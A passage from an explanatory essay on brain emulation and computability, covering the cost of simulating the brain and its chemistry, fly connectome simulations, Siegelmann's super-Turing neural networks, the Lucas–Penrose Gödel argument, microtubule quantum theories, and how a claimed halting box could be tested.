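| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of transmitters and of the molecules that cells make and use up |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
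| 8. Protein complexes | How proteins have joined together |
| 9. Distribution | Where these complexes are inside each cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

At a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most participants in an informal poll thought that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two thought that something coarser might do, and two thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the roadmap's estimates of the computing power needed for a human brain at the three favoured levels as 10<sup>18</sup>, 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations per second. Modulation enters at level 5 and transmitter concentrations at level 6, so by these estimates adding the chemistry makes an emulation between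 ten thousand and ten million times as expensive. (The membrane channels account for some of that.)

These estimates are old, and they were always rough. AI Impacts found that published figures for the human brain range from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> operations per second. The fastest supercomputer in 2008 could do about 10<sup>15</sup>, and in 2022 the American supercomputer Frontier passed 10<sup>18</sup>, the estimate for a spiking network.

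More recent estimates for simple neuron models are lower. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, depending on whether the program treats it as a single point or divides it into five parts. A whole mouse brain would need about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, which is within the capacity of one modern AI chip, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which takes four to seven chips. If each human neuron needed the same resources, 86 billion of them would require up to about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second and between 4,500 and 9,000 chips to hold the data. Large AI data centres already have more chips than that. Zanichelli and colleagues think that memory and the speed of the connections between chips are now bigger obstacles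 than computing power.

But this estimate is for a simulation with almost no chemistry. Whether that is enough depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Engineers can predict a laser's beam without following every atom because the atoms matter only through their combined effect. In a turbulent fluid, small swirls keep affecting large ones, so a program that leaves out the small swirls gets the large ones wrong. Emulating a brain requires a level at which the finer details matter only through their combined effect, as in the laser. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that one might lie at the synapse, where a simple rule could replace the detailed chemistry, or at the point where concentrations can replace individual molecules. They accept that whole-brain emulation is not feasible if no such level exists.

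### A network to imitate one neuron

One way to look for scale separation is to see how simple a replacement for a neuron can be. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London fed random spikes to a detailed simulation of one neuron in the rat cortex, which calculated the voltage and the state of the channels along its dendrites. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict, to the millisecond, when the simulated neuron would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to match it well. One of the best had seven layers of 128 units, so it used about 900 artificial neurons to imitate one cortical neuron.

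Much of that complexity came from the NMDA receptor, which passes current only if glutamate has bound to it and the voltage nearby is already raised. Inputs that arrive close together on a branch therefore have far more effect than the same inputs spread out. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with one hidden layer (between input and output) was enough.

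The figure of 900 depends heavily on the kind of network. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated neuron with a model that had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, where the original network had millions. They gave the model internal variables that fade at different speeds, as many quantities in a real neuron do. Both groups imitated a simulation rather than a living cell. The simulated neuron had no modulators, and its synapses never changed strength, so the experiments show that a program can compress the electrical effects of a neuron's channels, but they didn't test whether it can compress the chemistry.

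### A fly brain without chemistry

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated a fruit fly's brain with almost no chemistry in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Their model has 127,400 neurons and uses a wiring diagram with about 50 million synapses. Every neuron's voltage leaks back towards −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires if its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. A spike pushes the voltage of each receiving neuron up or down in proportion to the number of synapses between the two. The sending neuron's transmitter, which another program predicted from microscope images, determines only the direction of the push, and the model includes no other synaptic chemistry.

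The team adjusted only one number, the strength of a single synapse. At the value they chose, about 160 excitatory synapses must be active at once to make a resting neuron fire.

To test the model, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis, the tube it feeds with. Of the 11 types the model predicted would cause this, 10 did. Of the 95 it predicted would not, 4 did. The model was therefore right for 95% of the types, but always predicting no extension would have been right for 87%, because only 14 types caused it. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% were right, or 84% excluding this experiment.

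The model's more impressive successes are its surprising predictions. One group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connects directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, yet the model predicted that the group would barely activate that neuron, and experiments confirmed this. The model's accuracy also depended on the connection strengths. When the researchers shuffled them, simulated sugar activated the feeding muscle's motor neuron in only 1 of 100 runs, compared with every run when the strengths were correct.

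Some of the model's failures point to missing chemistry. Flies need a neuron called Usnea to start feeding, but the model predicted that silencing it would make no difference. The researchers suspected that Usnea works through peptides. When they blocked a peptide-processing gene in that neuron alone, the flies fed as poorly as if the neuron had been silenced. The model also did badly with some inhibitory neurons, because its neurons are silent until excited and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect.

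A more specialised model covers 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system. Its developers trained it to detect motion. Janelia's *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome* reports that it reproduces the results of more than two dozen earlier experiments. The developers acknowledge on Machine Learning for Science (2024) that it leaves out modulators, glia and electrical synapses.

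### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that Eon joined Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain model, and uses a few of the model's output neurons to control the body.

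The simulated brain controls less than the video suggests. In a real fly, more than a thousand neurons carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord), but Eon uses only a handful. These determine when the simulated fly turns, speeds up or grooms, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. The simulated fly's vision has little effect on its behaviour. Learning, hunger, hormones and modulators are mostly missing. Eon says the result does not prove that wiring alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour.

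Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports "91% behavior accuracy" for the embodied fly. Eon's own account does not include this figure, which Shiu and colleagues found for the brain model without a body.

Realistic movement is weak evidence that a simulated brain is accurate. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly. They connected signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked like a real one, although worms have no legs. Only the artificial network had been trained, and Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain.

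Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as an emulation only if it produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which might write just like that person but would probably invent an answer when asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out. Many popular demonstrations do not meet this standard. In September 2026, after the release of a wiring diagram of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, hobbyists posted videos of simulated flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of these simulations did not use the fly's own wiring for the whole path from sensation to movement. The fly in the title had learned one song and could not play others.

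A better test is to train nothing. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated 172,433 cells from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly. They kept the settings of Shiu's model and connected the network to a body with two fixed rules, one for the senses and one for the legs. The simulated flies then had to find 32 sources of odour behind walls in nine arenas:

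| Version | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Each neuron keeps its number of connections but gets different partners | 18% |
| Mushroom body (a centre for learning about smells) disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
| Same leg commands replayed with the senses switched off | 2% |

The behaviour therefore needs both the real wiring and feedback from the senses. This result is much stronger evidence than a lifelike video, although the rule that links the legs to the brain is still invented. When Minnick and colleagues activated a steering neuron on one side, the simulated fly turned away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

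Minnick and colleagues also modelled one effect of dopamine. In real flies, dopamine teaches the animal to avoid an odour by weakening the synapses through which active neurons in the mushroom body promote approach. The team wrote this as a simple rule for changing synapses, without simulating dopamine molecules, and their simulated fly learned to turn away from an odour it had previously approached.

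The simulation needed one correction that the wiring diagram could not supply. An odour activates 5 to 10% of the main neurons in a real mushroom body, but 68% of them fired in the simulation, so the simulated fly learned about every odour at once. The researchers reduced the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength, which brought the activity into a realistic range. Training then weakened the response to the trained odour by about a third, while the response to an odour that used different receptors fell by about a quarter as much.

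Outside the body, the researchers tested 15 simulated pathways with known roles, and seven behaved as they do in living flies. Some of the failures had identifiable causes. For example, the neuron that triggers an escape jump drives its muscle partly through an electrical synapse, a type of connection the wiring diagram does not include. The simulated pathway worked once the researchers added that synapse by hand.

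None of this takes much computing power. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) simulated the male fly's 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections on one inexpensive chip, slightly faster than real time on average. To save memory, Ye stored some values less precisely. Only 42% of the spikes then exactly matched the full-precision version, but the activity of the neurons as a whole was almost unchanged, with a correlation of at least 0.99. A cruder way of saving memory suppressed nearly two thirds of the spikes, so which values a program rounds can matter more than how many bits it uses.

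### Computable but impractical

None of these simulations has revealed a chemical process that a program cannot simulate. The more serious objection is that simulating all the chemistry in a human brain would take more resources than anyone will ever have. Chirimuuta left open whether the obstacle is more like the limit on today's energy supply or a cosmic limit, and the roadmap's estimates allow a rough answer. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations per second and uses 700 watts.

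| Level | Operations per second | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | 10<sup>18</sup> | 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10 million | 7 gigawatts |
| 6. Metabolome | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10 billion | 7 terawatts |

Seven gigawatts is the output of about seven large nuclear reactors, and seven terawatts is about twice the average output of all the world's power stations. The power actually needed would probably be higher, because chips seldom reach their top speed on this kind of work and spend much of their time moving data. Running the emulation slowly would reduce the power it needs. At a thousandth of normal speed, level 6 would need the same power as level 5 at normal speed, though it would be too slow to hold a conversation. By these estimates, emulating a brain with its chemistry is far beyond today's resources, but the obstacle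 is the supply of energy and chips, and better hardware could reduce it.

Simulating every molecule would take far more computation. A human brain contains about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> molecules, most of them water, and programs that track individual molecules usually advance in steps of about 10<sup>-15</sup> seconds. Even at one operation per molecule per step, running in real time would take 4 × 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second. On H100 chips, that would use more power than the Sun gives off. So if a brain's behaviour depended on the exact position of each molecule, emulation would be computable in principle but infeasible in practice.

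That is unlikely, given how noisy a living brain is. Some coarser details may not matter either, since lobster stomach rhythms persist despite large differences in synaptic strength, and a simulated fly can learn using a simple rule for dopamine. But these cases involve small nervous systems and simple tasks, and nobody has shown which chemical details a human cortex can do without.

The shortage of data may be harder to overcome than the shortage of computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron's connections in a zebrafish larva now costs roughly $100, down from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The images would fill more than 2 zettabytes (two billion terabytes). The largest piece of human brain mapped so far is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers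 have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Even a perfect map of this kind would omit most of the chemistry. Electron microscopes show where synapses are but little about which receptors and channels each cell has. Expansion microscopy, a newer method that swells the tissue so that ordinary microscopes can see fine details, preserves some protein labels and so can show where those proteins are. For living brains, researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds of known modulators. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

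An emulation could probably start from typical hormone and modulator levels instead of measured ones, because a person's levels rise and fall every day. Using typical receptor properties would be riskier, because two circuits that normally produce the same rhythm can respond differently to dopamine. Researchers would have to measure these properties or estimate them by adjusting the model until its activity matched recordings. That takes many runs, and *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) warns that such fitting is already difficult for large spiking models because they require so much computation and so many assumptions.

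Including glia would require more computing and scanning, but a program can simulate their signals with the same kinds of equations. On present evidence, transmitters and glia greatly increase the computing power and data an emulation needs but do not change what is computable.

Some discoveries would overturn that answer, such as a reaction in the brain whose rates no program could calculate and whose effects were large enough to alter behaviour. Another would be a small circuit that simulations kept getting wrong in the same way, however much detail researchers added and however well they measured it. Even then, an overlooked but ordinary process would be the first thing to suspect, as it was with Usnea. The estimate of the computing power needed could change more easily. It would rise enormously if behaviour turned out to depend on details below the level of concentrations. It would fall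 if a simulated worm or fly with simple rules for its modulators matched a living one when hungry, asleep and learning. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to study such small animals first to find out which details matter.

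## Models of mind and brain that exceed Turing machines

Step 2 of the argument for substrate independence would be false if a brain did something that no program can reproduce. A few researchers have tried to describe how a brain might do this. The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann worked with artificial neural networks. The philosopher John Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued from a theorem about the limits of proof, and Penrose later proposed a place in the neuron where this ability might come from.

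### What counts as super-Turing

A super-Turing process, also called hypercomputation, yields the values of a function that no Turing machine can compute, such as the halting function. Copeland defines a hypercomputer as any machine, real or imaginary, that can achieve more than a clerk working by rote. Nayebi (2012), in *Practical Intractability*, calls that definition "exceptionally vague". Super-Turing processes are easy to confuse with things that ordinary computers can do.

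Speed, for example, is not enough, because a computer that runs a billion times faster only gets the same answers sooner. Ord's *Hypercomputation* describes an imaginary machine that takes one second over its first step, half a second over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. It completes infinitely many steps within two seconds, so it can run any program and then report whether the program ever halts. That machine would be super-Turing, but no finite increase in speed brings an ordinary computer any closer to it. Parallel processing doesn't help either, because one processor can do the work of many by switching between their tasks.

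Letting a program toss fair coins does not extend what it can compute. If a coin-tossing program gives the right answer more than half the time for every input, an ordinary program can find that answer by working through the possible tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an endless random sequence is almost certain to be one that no Turing machine could produce, because almost all sequences are of that kind. But a record of coin tosses cannot be used to tell whether a given program halts.

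A program that interacts with people or learns from experience takes in information that its programmers did not give it, but it still responds according to rules. Cabessa and Villa's *Recurrent Neural Networks* describes a theorem that networks whose connection strengths are fractions can do exactly what Turing machines can do when both exchange signals with their surroundings indefinitely.

Standard quantum computers can compute only functions that Turing machines can also compute. A list of 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers describes the state of *n* quantum bits, and an ordinary program can update that list. For 50 quantum bits the list has about 10<sup>15</sup> entries, and for 300 it has more entries than the observable universe has atoms. A quantum computer may therefore be far faster at some tasks, but a Turing machine, with its unlimited tape and time, could eventually complete them too.

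### Networks with three kinds of weight

In the early 1990s Siegelmann and the mathematician Eduardo Sontag studied networks with a fixed, finite number of neurons. All the neurons update together, by the rule

*x<sub>i</sub>*(*t* + 1) = *σ*(Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *a<sub>ij</sub>* *x<sub>j</sub>*(*t*) + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *b<sub>ij</sub>* *u<sub>j</sub>*(*t*) + *c<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the activity of neuron *i*, and each *u<sub>j</sub>* is an input of 0 or 1. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed numbers. The function *σ* turns numbers below 0 into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves numbers in between unchanged.

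The weights of such a network determine what it can compute. If they are all integers and every neuron starts at 0 or 1, each sum is a whole number, so *σ* always gives 0 or 1. The network is then much like a McCulloch–Pitts network and can compute no more than a finite automaton.

If the weights can be fractions, one neuron can store a string of bits of any length. Its value is a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 in the string and the digit 3 for each 1. The string 101 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, or 55/64. To read the first bit, the network calculates *σ*(4*x* − 2), which is 1 here because 4 × 55/64 − 2 is more than 1. To remove that bit, it calculates 4*x* − 3, which gives 7/16, the code for the remaining string 01. Two such neurons can represent a Turing machine's tape, one for each side of the reading head. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that networks with fractional weights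 compute exactly what Turing machines compute. Siegelmann, in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, reports that 886 neurons are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine.

The third kind of weight is a real number, which can have endless digits that follow no rule. A network with real weights can answer any yes-or-no question about strings of bits, including questions that no Turing machine can answer, but the time it needs may grow exponentially with the length of the string. If the time can grow only as a fixed power of the length, the network can answer the questions in a class called P/poly.

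Siegelmann explains P/poly by imagining an all-knowing adviser who helps a Turing machine. The adviser may give a longer hint for longer inputs, but must give the same hint for all inputs of the same length. With such hints, the machine can solve some uncomputable problems in addition to ordinary ones. A network with real weights needs no adviser because the digits of its weights already contain the hints.

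### A weight that lists the answers

We can number all programs and define a weight *w* whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if program *n* halts and 0 if it runs forever. If programs 1, 3 and 4 halt and program 2 does not, *w* begins 0.1011.

The network can read these digits in the same way as the doubling map moves them. It doubles *w*, takes the whole-number part as the first answer, drops it and doubles again. Starting from 0.1011, this gives 1, 0, 1 and 1. After *n* doublings the network has the answer for program *n*, and it has solved a case of the halting problem without running the program. (Siegelmann and Sontag's networks use the base-4 code for their weights as well, because it leaves gaps between the numbers that the network has to tell apart.)

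Digit *n* adds either 2<sup>−*n*</sup> or nothing to the weight *w*, so an error of that size can change the answer. If *w* were a length on a scale of one metre, reading digit 33 would mean detecting a difference of about 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, roughly the width of an atom. Reading digit 116 would mean detecting a difference of about 10<sup>−35</sup> metres, which Ord gives as the quantum mechanical limit on measuring any distance. The synapses measured in the rat hippocampus were precise to under five bits, so a synapse with that precision could store the answers for four programs.

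The network exceeds every Turing machine only if *w* has infinitely many correct digits and the network can use them all. The first thousand digits encode the answers to a thousand questions, but an ordinary program can store those answers too, and the same is true of any finite number of digits.

In 2004 Martin Davis objected that such networks produce uncomputable answers only because somebody has put the answers in. To build a network with the weight *w*, an engineer would already need to know which programs halt. Siegelmann's own work with José Balcázar and Ricard Gavaldà supports this objection. They found an infinite series of classes between ordinary networks and those with unrestricted real weights. A network's place in the series depends on how much of the information in its weights a short program could not quickly generate. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and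 Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Strozecki, 2023) extended the series to networks that change over time or use chance. The neurons themselves add no power beyond that of a Turing machine with the same digits on its tape.

Siegelmann replies that a synapse might have an exact strength that nobody chose, just as planets move according to the exact strength of gravity whether or not anyone can measure it. This fairly answers the objection that nobody could build the network, but it does not explain why a synapse would have a useful strength. Almost every real number is uncomputable, but the digits of one picked at random are like coin tosses and would not help determine which programs halt. A simulation could use different random digits and, as far as anyone could tell, work just as well.

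### What noise does to the extra power

Gandy proved that machines made of separate parts cannot compute more than Turing machines can, but his proof does not cover Siegelmann's networks, because their activities vary continuously. Real neurons are noisy, however, and two theorems show how far noise limits what such networks can compute.

In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen considered networks whose activities stay within a limited range and shift slightly at random at every step. They required the network to be right with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin. Under a mild condition on how smoothly the noise spreads, they proved that the network can do no more than a finite automaton, however small the noise is, even with real weights and unlimited time. Such a network is therefore weaker than a Turing machine.

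Maass and Orponen proved that, for any task a finite automaton can do, some noisy network can do it without error, provided the noise never changes a unit's activity by more than a certain amount.

Gaussian (bell-curve) noise has no such limit, since large disturbances are rare but always possible. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag determined exactly which sets of strings a network can recognise under noise like this. Each set consists of a finite list of strings, plus all strings that have one of a finite list of endings. Such a network can tell whether a string ends with 0, but not whether a string of any length begins with 0, which a finite automaton with three states can do.

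The reason is that the noise gradually erases the effect of earlier input. At every step, the noise has at least a small chance, *c*, of putting the network into a state unrelated to its previous one. In the cases the proof covers, the chance that this has not happened after *r* steps is at most (1 − *c*)<sup>*r*</sup>, and the first symbol can change the probability of a "yes" by no more than that. To be right 75% of the time, the network must answer yes to at least 75% of strings that begin with 0 and to at most 25% of the others, a difference of 50 percentage points. If *c* is 0.1, the largest possible difference is 48 points after seven more symbols, so the network fails. If *c* is 0.001, it fails after about 700 symbols.

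The two theorems rule out a noisy network that keeps using deeper and deeper digits of its weights, which was the source of the super-Turing power. They don't imply that people forget how a sentence began, because they concern strings of unlimited length, and a large network that keeps many copies of each signal could make *c* so small that forgetting would take longer than a lifetime. A laptop whose circuits suffered Gaussian noise would also eventually lose information about early inputs.

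Bournez and Pouly describe similar results for other continuous systems, in which a little noise makes otherwise uncomputable long-run averages computable. They also discuss a proposed physical law under which a system's memory would limit what it can compute, even if it runs forever. Mathematicians have proved this for several kinds of system and noise, but not for every physical system.

### Learning digits, biased coins and changing weights

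Siegelmann replies to these objections in *Turing on Super-Turing and Adaptivity* that the networks do not need infinite precision, because a network that runs for *T* steps uses only about the first *T* digits of its weights. A Turing machine's tape is similarly unlimited in theory, but any finite run uses only part of it.

The comparison is incomplete because a machine can start with a blank tape and write on it as it runs, but the extra digits of a weight have to be correct before the network reads them. Siegelmann suggests that the network could learn these digits in time, and that only the opening digits need to be uncomputable. But any finite string of digits is computable, because a program can print it. So the network would have to keep learning uncomputable digits forever, and something else would have to supply them.

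On noise, Siegelmann proposes that neurons could have a fixed precision while the network grows, and that some apparent biological noise may carry information. Growth would protect the network's memory, but it would provide super-Turing power only if the pattern of growth were uncomputable.

Chance can add power in one special case. Suppose a network has ordinary fractional weights and one coin that lands heads with probability *w*. The network can estimate *w* by tossing the coin repeatedly and counting heads. Siegelmann proved that such networks exceed Turing machines, though by less than networks with real weights do.

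When a coin's bias is estimated by counting heads, the typical error after *N* tosses is about 1/(2√*N*), so reading *n* binary digits of the bias takes roughly 4<sup>*n*</sup> tosses. Ten digits need about a million tosses and fifty need about 10<sup>30</sup>. A synapse that releases transmitter at random is a biological version of the coin, with each arriving spike counting as one toss. Ten spikes a second for eighty years would give about 25 billion tosses. That is enough for 17 digits if the probability of release never changed. The coin must also have the right uncomputable bias. Siegelmann accepts Maass and Sontag's finding that continuous noise can reduce a network to remembering only its latest inputs.

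Networks with changing weights avoid the problem of precision. Siegelmann and Jérémie Cabessa proved that a network whose weights switch between two values can have as much power as one with real weights. A brain could surely tell a strong synapse from a weak one. The noise theorems do not settle this case, because they apply only to networks that follow the same rule at every step. Ord gives a similar example, a light that flashes on and off in a fixed but uncomputable pattern, and notes that current physics does not forbid it.

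This is the best version of the idea, but Davis's objection applies to it too. Cabessa and Villa point out that the network exceeds a Turing machine only if its weights change in a pattern that no Turing machine could produce. Synapses change because of chemistry, and the known chemistry is either computable or random. Cabessa and Villa "prefer to remain cautious" about whether biological networks have super-Turing powers, and recommend the models for describing features of the brain that other models leave out.

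Siegelmann is less cautious and writes that "any system that allows adaptation of its program is beyond Turing". This is wrong as stated, because a universal machine can rewrite the program on its own tape, and artificial neural networks learn on ordinary computers. Siegelmann distinguishes living things from machines that update themselves by rules somebody wrote in advance, but a brain's learning rules could be computable even though nobody wrote them. If the world did supply an animal with uncomputable information, a computer with the same sensors would receive it too.

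### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Lucas and Penrose looked for something people can do that no program can. Their argument uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It concerns any set of axioms and rules that covers basic arithmetic and that a program could apply. If such a set is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, then there is a true statement about numbers that it cannot prove.

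Gödel constructed this statement, usually called *G*, so that it is true if and only if the system does not prove it. A consistent system can't prove *G*, and so *G* is true. Lucas published an argument from this to the nature of the mind in 1961, and Penrose developed it in two books, in 1989 and 1994. In outline it goes like this:

1. Suppose that some program lists exactly the statements about numbers that a human mathematician could ever establish.
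2. The program is consistent, because what mathematicians establish is true.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true statement *G* that is not on the program's list.
4. The mathematician can know that the program is consistent, and can therefore establish *G*.
5. So *G* is on the list after all, which contradicts step 3.
6. So no such program exists.

Step 3 is a theorem, and steps 5 and 6 follow from the rest. Step 4 is the weak point. Gödel's reasoning shows that *G* is true *if* the program is consistent, and a program can usually prove this conditional statement too. To go further than the program, the mathematician has to know that the program is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

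We are in a poor position to know that a program capturing everything a mathematician could establish would never contradict itself. The program might be as complicated as a brain, and even if someone printed it out, we might not recognise it as a description of our own reasoning. Careful mathematicians have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few principles that seemed to be plain logic, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction that followed from them.

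Step 2 is doubtful for the same reason. Mathematicians sometimes believe false things, and a program that also lists their mistakes may be inconsistent, in which case Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it. Turing had already noticed that arguments of this kind require a machine never to make mistakes. In a 1947 lecture that Siegelmann quotes, he suggested that a machine might "display intelligence at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes". Step 2 of the argument for substrate independence requires only a program of that sort. A simulation of a mathematician's brain would follow the equations for neurons and reproduce the errors along with the insights, without having to be a consistent system of proof.

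Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that the argument concerns only what they accept as beyond doubt after reflection. In 1994 he gave a new version in which mathematicians suppose that a particular program describes them, and combine this with their confidence that their own reasoning is sound. This does lead to a contradiction, but David Chalmers argued the following year that the contradiction comes from the confidence. Anyone who is certain that all their own reasoning is sound, and who reasons well enough about that certainty, can derive a contradiction whether or not a program describes them.

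Much of the argument's appeal has always come from an informal intuition, shared by many people, that mathematicians *see* why a theorem is true and that a machine shuffling symbols could not. The AI proofs of 2026 have weakened this intuition considerably. Programs on digital computers have now solved problems that defeated mathematicians for decades, so a computable process can produce deep and original mathematics. Whether those programs understand their proofs as a person does is a separate question.

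A program could prove any number of hard theorems without refuting the formal argument, which is only that each consistent program misses some truth that we can establish. A program's failure at some problem does not support the argument either, because people fail at problems too. The argument still depends on whether we could know that a program matching our own abilities was consistent.

### Quantum events in microtubules

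If Penrose is right that mathematical understanding is uncomputable, some physical process in the brain must be uncomputable too. In the 1990s he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process happens in microtubules, which are hollow tubes about 25 millionths of a millimetre wide, made of a protein called tubulin. Microtubules give cells their shape and serve as tracks for moving molecules.

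The proposal has four parts:

1. Tubulin molecules enter a superposition, a quantum state that combines two or more arrangements of the molecule.
2. The superposition spreads across many tubulins and lasts until a gravitational effect ends it, which Penrose calls objective reduction.
3. Which arrangement results is neither determined by any program nor purely random.
4. Each such event contributes a moment of experience and influences when neurons fire.

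Penrose estimates that a superposition lasts about *ħ*/*E*, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, about 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds, and *E* measures the gravitational difference between the combined arrangements. A superposition ends sooner when this difference is larger. For one to end every 25 milliseconds, in step with one of the brain's faster rhythms, *E* would have to be about 4 × 10<sup>−33</sup> joules.

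Only the third part of the proposal involves anything uncomputable. In standard quantum mechanics, the outcome would be random, with probabilities that a program can calculate. Penrose expects a future theory of quantum gravity to replace this randomness with something uncomputable, but no such theory exists, and the formula for timing does not provide one. Quantum effects in microtubules would therefore not be enough for the brain to exceed Turing machines.

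Most of the scientific dispute has been about whether the superpositions could last. When a quantum system interacts with its surroundings, its superposition soon stops having detectable effects, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the charged particles around a microtubule would cause decoherence in about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds. That is a hundred billion times shorter than a hundredth of a second, and far too short to affect a spike.

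Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski answered in 2002 that Tegmark had tested a different model. He had assumed arrangements about 24 millionths of a millimetre apart, whereas their theory involves much smaller separations. With this and other corrections, they calculated a time of 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds, and they argued that ordered water and other shielding around the microtubule might extend it to between 10 and 100 milliseconds. They were right that the separation matters, but their corrected figure is too short without the shielding, and nobody has shown that living neurons shield their microtubules in this way.

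More recent experiments have tested whether microtubules are involved in anaesthesia. In 2023 Aarat Kalra and colleagues reported that energy from ultraviolet light travelled further through microtubules than a standard theory predicted, and that the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane shortened the distance. In 2024 a group led by Michael Wiest gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules. The rats took over a minute longer on average to lose consciousness under isoflurane.

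The rat experiment is some evidence that isoflurane works partly through microtubules. It is much weaker evidence for quantum effects, because microtubules have many ordinary functions in neurons, and a drug that stabilises them could alter how cells transport molecules or respond to an anaesthetic. The experiment with light measured energy movement more directly, but in isolated microtubules rather than a working brain.

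Neither experiment tested uncomputability. The researchers measured a distance and a delay, and a program could calculate both from either an ordinary or a quantum model. Even if researchers clearly showed that consciousness depends on long-lasting superpositions in microtubules, the outcomes of those superpositions could still follow the usual, computable probabilities.

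## What would show that a brain does something no Turing machine can

Neither long-lasting quantum states in neurons nor a record of what a person said or did would show that a brain does something no Turing machine can. Any such record is finite, so a program could reproduce it from a lookup table, even if the record contained correct answers to a million questions about whether programs halt.

Only an infinite set of questions can be uncomputable, and nobody can observe more than a finite part of it. Philosophers call this the verification problem. A machine that supposedly solves the halting problem is the clearest example.

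### Testing a halting box

Suppose we have a sealed box that takes a program as input and displays either "halts" or "never halts". In *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (2007), Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil asked what we could learn about such a box from its inputs and outputs alone.

If the box wrongly shows "never halts", we can expose the error by running the program until it stops, but running a program can't expose a wrong "halts", because the program might still stop later. A mathematician can sometimes prove that a program runs forever, but no fixed set of sound axioms and rules is enough to prove this for every program that does.

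If we required the box to give the exact step at which each program halts, we could run the program for that many steps and expose an error of either kind. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, proved a more general result. If each observation can have infinitely many outcomes, a program can sometimes detect any error in a theory even though no program can compute its predictions. If each observation has only finitely many possible outcomes, this is impossible for a theory that predicts the outcome of every observation.

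Real observers are in the finite case, because people and instruments can distinguish only a finite number of signals at a time. The box would have to print a long step number one digit at a time. If it were still printing after a year, we could not tell whether it would ever finish.

For some uncomputable tasks, though, yes-or-no answers are enough to expose every error. Suppose the box is given programs that print either 0 or 1 if they halt. It has to predict which digit each program prints, and either answer is acceptable for a program that never halts. The box can be wrong only about programs that halt, so running the programs will eventually expose any mistake. Yet no program can do this task, because another program could use it to predict its own output and then print the opposite digit.

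Tests can refute some claims of super-Turing power, but passing them does not confirm such a claim, because a lookup table could have passed the same tests.

### Settling on the right verdict eventually

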